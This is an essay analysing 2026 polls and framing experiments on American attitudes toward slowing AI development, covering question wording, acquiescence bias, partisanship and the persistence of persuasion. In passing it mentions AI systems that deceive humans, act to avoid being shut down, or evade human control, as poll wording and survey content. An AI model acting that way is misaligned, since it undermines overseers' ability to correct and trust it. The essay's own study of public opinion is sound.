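Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, eight days after Amodei's first pacing essay. In the poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, so the true share is probably lower. When asked about slowing down, 55% said it was a good thing, 13% said it was a bad thing, and almost a third said neither. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei was asking for.

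A week later AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI, and 64% chose "too fast" (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Two earlier surveys asked similar questions: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group, runs to track opinion on AI.

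| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pollsters' results often differ by several points, so I would read all three 2026 polls as showing "roughly two-thirds".

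The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It was also 52% in August 2026, TechSpot's *Pew survey* reported. Worried people may feel more strongly now than they did in 2023, however. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year, to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who were angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

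How many people appear to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe depends heavily on what a poll asks. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 52% were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. But when Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked in April 2023 how likely this was, it estimated that only 9% of adults considered extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These answers are compatible, since people can reasonably worry about something they don't expect. The 2023 results are also three years old, and AI models have changed a great deal since then.

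### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across the 25 countries. Pew has since surveyed 37 countries, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a mix of concern and excitement, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

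In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos reaches mainly urban, educated people in China, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, there is little sign of public pressure on the Chinese government to slow AI development. British opinion looks more like American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, 60% of Britons favored banning AI smarter than humans.

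### Why politicians can ignore a majority

Few of these people vote on the issue, and hardly anyone named it as their top concern before the midterms. In 2023, Rethink Priorities likewise estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Two months later, its researchers Elsey and Moss found support for the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but again estimated that most adults did not actively worry about AI.

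One reason is that many people don't expect AI to affect them much. In a poll from late spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 19% expected AI to have a great deal of impact on their lives, while 38% expected little or none. Another is that people give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down.

Politicians mostly care about how many votes an issue will change. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 550 favor slowing AI and 130 oppose it, the same proportions as in the Ipsos poll. If 2% of the supporters would switch candidates over the issue, a politician who backs a slowdown gains 11 votes. If 10% of the opponents would switch, perhaps because they build data centers, she loses 13. She ends up two votes behind, even though about four times as many voters favor her position as oppose it. Gun control is a real example, since a 2013 bill to extend background checks failed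 in the Senate even though about nine in ten Americans supported checks for all gun buyers.

Low salience also means that a politician who votes for a slowdown will lose few votes, so donors, party leaders and her own opinions may influence her decision more. But salience can rise, and in June 2026, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favors regulating AI.

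### Two different 64 percents

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside its October 2025 call for a prohibition. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. This accurately reports one answer but makes opinion sound more settled than it was.

In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette reports that it asked people to rate several approaches one at a time, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". An immediate pause until developers prove safety got 64% support, and "slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both. Someone could consistently support both, wanting a pause first and slow development afterward, but respondents never had to choose between them. Some answers from the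 people who knew least about what AI can do are harder to reconcile. The pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development.

Another question in the same poll did make people choose a single position on superhuman AI:

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
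| "Ambiguous", in Bryson Gillette's grouping | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The first two rows also happen to add up to 64%. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, but only 34% said that. The other 30% said "never". Transformer gave the two figures separately, which is clearer. The distinction matters for the institute's own statement, which would lift the ban if scientists and the public were satisfied, while the 30% would presumably keep it.

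Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and told reporters that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100%, so his figure includes the roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and everyone who was unsure.

The poll also gave people a good deal to read. Its description of superhuman AI said that many researchers thought it could arrive within "months or even weeks" of expert-level AI, and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. The description wasn't one-sided, but few people would have had all this in mind if a pollster had just phoned them. People then rated possible reasons *not* to develop the technology, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. Some may have meant it, but I suspect more misread the double negative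 and meant that extinction would be bad.

### Agreeing with everything

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out because they are distracted, uninterested or being polite. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research, calls this acquiescence bias. The effect is unusually clear in the 2023 AIMS survey, where 71% said they supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the question was instead about opposition, 37% said they opposed it. The two figures add up to 108%, even though nobody can consistently hold both views.

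If everyone either agreed or disagreed with the statement they were shown, the simplest explanation is that 63% really supported the regulation, 29% really opposed it, and 8% would agree with either statement. That would produce 71% agreement with the statement for the regulation and 37% with the statement against it. Support would still be above 60% without acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, so acquiescence makes the majority look larger but doesn't account for it.

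Ipsos's results fit the same pattern. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a March Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed with the statement that AI development needed to slow down. When Ipsos asked in September whether slowing was good or bad, 55% called it good, even though the company heads had just endorsed the idea. Researchers still use both formats. In the questionnaire for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people place AI on a scale from opportunity to risk, then rate how far they agree with the one-sided statement that AI "requires regulation".

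### Compared with what?

The AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely voters shows how much answers depend on the alternatives offered. It presented a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, against two other policies. It took a similar approach to local data centers.

| Proposal | Alternative | For the proposal | For the alternative |
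|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centers | Data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A campaigner could truthfully say that 63% of voters prefer a ban, and a company lobbyist that only 21% do. Most surprisingly, 82% in the same poll agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, a position quite close to the ban that only 21% chose over safety standards. "Smarter than humans" probably sounds further off than "more powerful than today's", and the agree-or-disagree question didn't offer safety standards as an alternative.

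The question's wording favored the standards, though, because it described them as meant to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, without addressing whether they would work. If voters had read that a dangerous model might pass its tests, more of them might have chosen the ban. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found a similar preference for rules over prohibition. One reply to the case for building data centers, which demanded that technology companies pay their fair share, won by 44 points, while another that called for slowing or stopping construction won by 4.

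Most questions also omit the drawbacks of slowing down. In the September Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, but few people would reject an option described as responsible. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters which was riskier, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. The cautious answer still led but fell short of a majority, with 43% saying limited regulation was riskier, 33% saying strict rules were, and 23% not sure.

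### The middle option

Pollsters disagree about whether to offer a neutral answer. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites research by Jon Krosnick and colleagues which found that some people choose it to avoid thinking. But leaving it out pushes people without an opinion to pick a side. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans. AP-NORC let people reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Someone who saw only the Fox poll might think that each party had the confidence of about half of voters.

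Neutral answers also matter in the oldest comparison, from the weeks after the 2023 pause letter. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58–61% in favor of a pause and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral wording. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000, and that other leaders disagreed. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral.

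Rethink Priorities thinks its wording may explain the lower figure. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's versions also included a counterargument and still found 60% support. The two organizations recruited people differently, which may explain part of the gap. A third 2023 survey, AIMS, found 69% support for a six-month pause.

### Who pays for the poll

An organization that commissions a poll chooses the questions, the wording and the headline result. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, emphasized opposition to superhuman AI, while the AI Policy Institute emphasized standards. Both used real results, but each poll also contained results that could have supported a different headline.

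The sponsor can also affect how researchers classify people. Bryson Gillette reported that better-informed adults were more worried about superhuman AI. It measured knowledge partly by whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had heard the safety warnings would score higher, so the finding is partly circular. However, people who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

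Still, sponsorship doesn't explain the overall pattern. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), by the survey company Verasight, found that 67% favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. That is slightly more support than the Future of Life Institute found. Pew and AP-NORC, which have no campaign to promote, also find majorities who think AI is moving too fast.

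### What a fair question would contain

A fair question about slowing AI would say what has to stop, for how long and who would enforce it. It would give each option a realistic cost, include regulation as an alternative to a ban, and let people say they don't know. Here is one possible version:

Which comes closest to your view of what the government should do about AI systems more capable than today's?

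1. Stop companies from training them until independent scientists agree they are safe, even if this delays medical advances and helps other countries catch up.
2. Let companies train them if they pass mandatory safety tests, even though a dangerous system might pass.
3. Let companies decide for themselves, even though some may take serious risks to stay ahead.
4. I don't know enough to say.

The pollster should vary the order of the first three options, then ask whether a candidate's position on this would change the person's vote, to measure how much the issue matters to people as well as what they think. No wording is neutral. A company lobbyist, for example, would probably want "serious risks" removed. The best test is therefore to give different versions to random groups and publish all the results.

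### Before and after September

Before September 2026, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most safety questions. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. In Napolitan's March poll, Republicans were if anything slightly more likely than Democrats to consider light regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. The parties differed more when a question involved foreign governments. Fox News found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently.

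Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, and Trump's "hoax" posts followed two days later. AP-NORC's poll at the end of the month found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Comparing this with the June poll can't establish whether Trump split the parties, because the questions differed. The June poll found a 9-point gap in *concern* about AI among likely voters from an opt-in online panel. Nobody seems to have published the party breakdown of an identical question about slowing AI asked just before and just after these events.

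Reuters/Ipsos asked in both August and September whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The share who said yes rose from 36% to 39%, but the September poll alone had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The question was also about AI's effects rather than the pace of its development, and Reuters reported no party breakdown.

In the spring, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center repeated its main questions in June and July and published the answers by party. Both rounds came before September, so a third would show whether Republicans had since changed their views.

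For now, a large overall shift looks unlikely, since two careful pollsters found 63% answering "too fast" in February and 64% in late September. But opposite changes by party could have cancelled out. If Democrats had become 6 points more worried after the company heads spoke, and Republicans 6 points less worried after Trump did, the national figure would hardly have changed. Rutgers found that attitudes had already begun to shift along party lines by August. In late 2024, Democrats had been more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. So even a real party gap in September might have started earlier.

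Whatever effect President Trump's message had on his party, most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast two weeks after he called the danger a hoax, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. They also report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

### Sex, age and income

Women are consistently warier of AI than men. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. In Napolitan's poll, 47% of men and 32% of women agreed that AI was good for America. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. It also found that women were less likely to expect AI to surpass human intelligence, so greater belief in superintelligence can't explain their caution.

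Polls conflict on how concern about AI varies with age. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, concern rises from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern is rising. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs.

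The questions differ, and a young person can be excited about AI's growth and still expect it to ruin her career. But the difference in samples may matter more. Pew recruits its panel at random, while the AI Policy Institute used panels that anyone can join, where careless answers are more common among the young. When Pew asked people on such a panel whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. The AI Policy Institute helped reduce this problem by giving less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but I would still trust Pew more on how opinion differs by age.

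There is less evidence on income. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the immediate pause was the second most popular approach among households earning under $50,000, but it wasn't in the top three among those earning over $100,000. Richer people were also more likely to expect companies to build expert-level AI (82% to 67%). Trust may matter more than income. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the AIMS data and found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing or banning AI, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

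## Experiments on whether warnings change minds

To find out whether a frame changes opinions, researchers have to randomly assign who sees it. Polls can't show whether Amodei, Hinton or Trump changed anyone's mind, because they record what people think at one moment, and people who have heard a warning differ in many ways from people who haven't.

### Why researchers assign people at random

Suppose 60% of people who watch a documentary about superintelligence favor a pause afterward, compared with 50% of people who didn't watch it. The film may have won over a tenth of its audience or nobody, because people who choose to see such a film are probably more worried to begin with. Asking the same viewers before and after the film helps, but big news may break in between, and some viewers will give the answer they think the organizers want.

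Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of 2,000 people read a warning and which read nothing. The two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, anxiety and every other trait, including those nobody measured, and they are exposed to the same news. Any later difference between them comes from the warning or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck is likely to produce. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 people in each group, so a researcher who finds no effect in a small experiment may have had too few people to detect one.

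Most of the experiments on AI warnings used online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for money, rather than random samples of the public. Random assignment lets these experiments show that a text changed the participants' answers, but other people might respond more or less strongly.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers who study the harm AI already does have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from it. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, Nature told people to stop discussing "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while existing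 systems contribute to wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography. A House of Lords committee didn't rule out catastrophe, but it also warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential threats, another read five about its present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines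 in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would read different content in the same style. A control group read no headlines.

Depending on the experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

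| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem about a quarter of a point more plausible on a five-point scale. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are also positive, although only the 0.18 is clearly larger than chance would produce. These figures should be negative if fear of one danger reduced fear of another.

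The exception came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms lower, as the critics would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. After a correction for this, the May result narrowly missed the threshold, and it didn't appear again in the larger June experiment.

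People considered present harms much more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. This is odd, since it's hard to think of anything with a greater impact than human extinction. They probably meant that both would be very bad.

These results count strongly against the idea that ordinary readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or jobs. They are much weaker evidence about officials, who were the main concern of Hanna, Bender and the House of Lords committee. A survey respondent can rate every danger a 10, but a legislature that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to rogue agents can't use it to discuss wrongful arrests. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones.

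Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and he doesn't think either has happened. For example, after President Biden's 2023 executive order, he saw safety and ethics campaigners benefit from each other's work even though they were reluctant to cooperate. Few of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and his colleagues collected mentioned existential risk, so news coverage doesn't support the argument much either.

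### One sentence or a whole article

The effect of a warning depends partly on how much of it people read. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) had some Americans read a single sentence about AI. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no such sentence, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Some people also saw pictures, including menacing robots from films, but the pictures made no difference on their own, which is slight evidence against the worry that such films determine what people think about AI.

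Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen suspected that one sentence was too little to change people's minds. For *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Science Communication, 2025), they had people read one of two versions of an invented news article of just over 400 words. One version described the promise of better diagnoses, safer streets and personalized teaching. The other covered the same subjects but with warnings about serious errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. The researchers ran the experiment in May 2024 with 3,165 members of an online panel matched to the census.

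They asked most of their questions on seven-point scales. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear effect | +0.21 |
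| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The last question comes closest to measuring support for slowing AI, since anyone who strongly agrees with it would presumably want companies to delay new products for quite some time. The risk article also reduced trust in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points, which could be a drawback for campaigners who want people to accept scientists' judgement about superintelligence.

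These effects are much larger than Bingaman's, but they probably overstate what the articles did. Palm and her colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so it kept people who would have skimmed one. It ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two groups. If the groups started out equal in size, the rule may have removed about a third of the readers, and those who remained would not be quite comparable with the control group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other is fairer, because the same rule applied to both. Those who read about risks supported AI development 0.91 points less than those who read about benefits, so the content of the articles clearly mattered.

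Each article also combined several arguments. Nobody can tell from the results whether surveillance, medical errors or something else moved people.

### Does it matter if an AI "thinks"?

Amodei called OpenAI's agents a "fanatically devoted collective". Many critics worry that even milder human terms make AI systems seem cleverer or more frightening than they are. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such language affects readers' views.

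Between January and May 2026, Americans on Prolific were assigned packets to read. Four packets, each seven or eight pages long, covered either large language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. For each topic, one packet used human-like language and the other gave the same facts without it. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet contained severe warnings about AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading and had to pass a comprehension test, which left 815 responses, 97 of them from people who read the fifth packet.

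The human-like language made almost no difference. The evidence favored no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including views on losing control of AI and on its overall effect on society, and was inconclusive on the other. So a reporter who writes that a model "decided" to do something is probably not changing many readers' minds about AI. Stronger words such as "fanatically" might still matter, because Hou's team deliberately edited neutral explanations.

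The fifth packet, labeled "Doomsday", checked whether the experiment could detect a change in views. If even severe warnings hadn't changed readers' answers, the main result of no change would have meant little. Readers of this packet came away with a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues calculated that the answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't.

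That number doesn't measure the size of the change or prove what caused it. The calculation compared the 97 readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of a control group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which may explain some of that change. The question about society stayed the same, which makes that result more convincing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, the subject of most warnings of catastrophe.

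### Electricity and the environment

Most Americans who oppose data centers aren't thinking about superintelligence. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested an environmental frame, which is closer to their complaints. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing. The positive text described how AI can save energy in buildings and speed up the move away from fossil fuels. The negative text compared the electricity that AI uses with the consumption of entire countries. Half the readers of each text were told that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from a journalist, but the source made little difference.

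People then answered on scales from −100 to 100. Without any prompting, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment as slightly positive, at 8.5 on average. The negative text lowered that average by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. The negative text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although it covered only the environment.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged 42 in the control group, and the negative text raised it by 5.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of this change, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the text had no effect. The more common two-sided test doubles it to about 0.054, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The text may well have a real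 effect on support for regulation, but this result is too weak to base a campaign on.

The negative text also reduced people's stated intention to use AI in future by 9.3 points, but it didn't make them less interested in buying an AI thermostat.

### Slowing down, China and rival messages

Very few experiments have asked people about slowing AI itself. In a master's dissertation at Oxford, summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, 1,200 Americans read about existential risk in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, or were in a control group. The fearful version had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. For regulation, convincing people that rules would work seemed even more important. This second finding is weaker because the texts were randomly assigned, but the emotions and beliefs people formed were not.

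*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that direct warnings about existential risk don't mobilize the public. This is compatible with the dissertation, because saying in a survey that you support a pause takes far less effort than writing to a senator.

People may also support a rule without changing their own behavior. For *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, researchers told 482 parents, but not another 511, that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. At first both groups thought AI helped. Afterward, the informed parents thought on average that it did harm, and the groups differed by a sizable 0.43 standard deviations. The informed parents were still willing to pay as much for AI tools as before, but their support for restrictions that would apply to everyone rose.

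Those parents were in much the same position as the AI companies. A mother may think all children would be better off without the tool and still buy it so that hers don't fall behind classmates who have it. This fits Amodei's explanation of why companies want a common rule instead of slowing down alone. It also suggests that people who keep using ChatGPT may be sincere when they tell pollsters that AI should slow down.

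#### The race with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a January 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes the main experiment on the China race. Zhang and Dafoe assigned Americans to read different messages about an AI arms race. One urged the US to stay ahead, and another warned that the race itself could be dangerous. The messages did little to change people's preferences, except that the warning caused a 27% drop in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI. Making the race sound urgent didn't noticeably increase support for joining it, perhaps because many Americans already wanted to stay ahead. The result is a poor guide to opinion in 2026 because the experiment took place years before ChatGPT, when few people had thought about the subject.

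Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Every respondent saw the question framed as a race with China, so the poll can't show how many answers that framing changed. A pollster could measure this by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample. No one seems to have published such an experiment on Amodei's pacing proposal.

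#### When people hear both sides

Most of the experiments showed each person only one side. Bingaman and colleagues tested competing frames, but their one-sentence frames moved opinion so little that there was little effect for an opposing frame to cancel out.

Palm's articles would make a better test. If their effects on support for AI development simply added up, a person who read both would end up 0.43 points less supportive, about two-thirds of the drop from the warning alone. Chong and Druckman's work on other issues suggests that the result would depend on how strong people found each article. Palm and her colleagues call for this kind of experiment.

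### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

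They asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose by 6 points, to 57%, and 54 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

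Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is the best sign that the arguments themselves had some effect, because a wish to please the speaker would presumably have influenced the experts too, though newcomers may be more deferential.

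The survey had no control group, and its respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with a terrifying title. Their median answer before the event was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered only before the event, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Soares and Kestin were also measuring the effect of their own event. They acknowledge most of these problems. They give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, which is good evidence that more people moved up than down but can't show why they moved.

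The organizers could have randomly assigned half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after it. The two halves would have been alike on average, and nobody would have answered the same question twice. Some people might still have wanted to please the speaker, but a difference between the halves would have been much easier to attribute to the event.

*Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier before-and-after study with the same weakness. Fifty people saw or read each of ten media items about existential risk. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is close to the shift at Harvard, but the similarity doesn't make up for the weakness both studies share.

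### How far opinions move

The table compares the studies. Where researchers used different rating scales, the percentages show the change in the average rating as a share of the scale's full length. The comparisons are rough because the questions differ.

| Study | Compared with | Change in beliefs about AI | Change in views on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random control group | AI can cause existential harm: +6–7% | – |
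| Palm and colleagues | Random control group, with uneven exclusions | AI will improve life: −13% | Regulation matters: +3.5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Random control group | AI helps the environment: −15% | Support for regulation: +3% |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Random control group | – | Support for developing AI: −3 points |
| *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* | Random control group | AI helps quantitative skills: −0.43 standard deviations | Support for restrictions rose |
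| Hou and colleagues, severe warnings | The same 97 people before reading | AI's effect on society: less positive | – |
| Kestin and Soares | The same 89 people before the event | Chance of catastrophe: +6 points | AI risk should be a global priority: +3 points |
| *Paper summary* | The same 500 people beforehand | Chance of extinction: +6.8 points | – |

Warnings made people more worried in every one of these studies, and none found that they backfired overall. This is informative because readers could easily have found talk of extinction absurd and trusted the speaker's other claims less.

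In both Palm's and Brodeur's experiments, views on regulation shifted only about a fifth to a quarter as much as the belief that moved most. One likely reason is that most people already favored regulation, which left less room for change. Another is that views on regulation also depend on party, trust in government and what people think the rules would cost, none of which a short text about AI changes.

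Negative texts also tended to move general attitudes further than positive ones, and had twice the effect on Palm's main question. However, Brodeur's positive text did more to increase support for subsidies and smart appliances, probably because it was about energy savings in buildings. Neither pair of texts was designed to be equally persuasive, so these results don't prove that fear persuades people more than hope does.

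A message that shifts opinion by 3 points among the people who see it would matter in a close election if everyone saw it. If only a tenth of voters see it, national opinion shifts by 0.3 points, which no ordinary poll could detect.

### How long it lasts

Nearly all of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the warning. The best evidence on what happens later comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of experiments in which AI systems and skilled people tried to change others' attitudes on topics other than the dangers of AI. In September 2026, that study's researchers contacted 2,782 participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

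| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be zero |

The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, and it was unclear whether any of the human persuaders' effect remained. *Paper summary* gives a more hopeful picture, citing earlier research in which about half of an effect tended to persist. Both could be right, because how much remains depends on when researchers measure it. An effect that halves every three and a half months falls to about a seventh after ten months. At that rate, the 0.67-point drop in support for AI development among Palm's readers would have shrunk to less than a tenth of a point by the following March.

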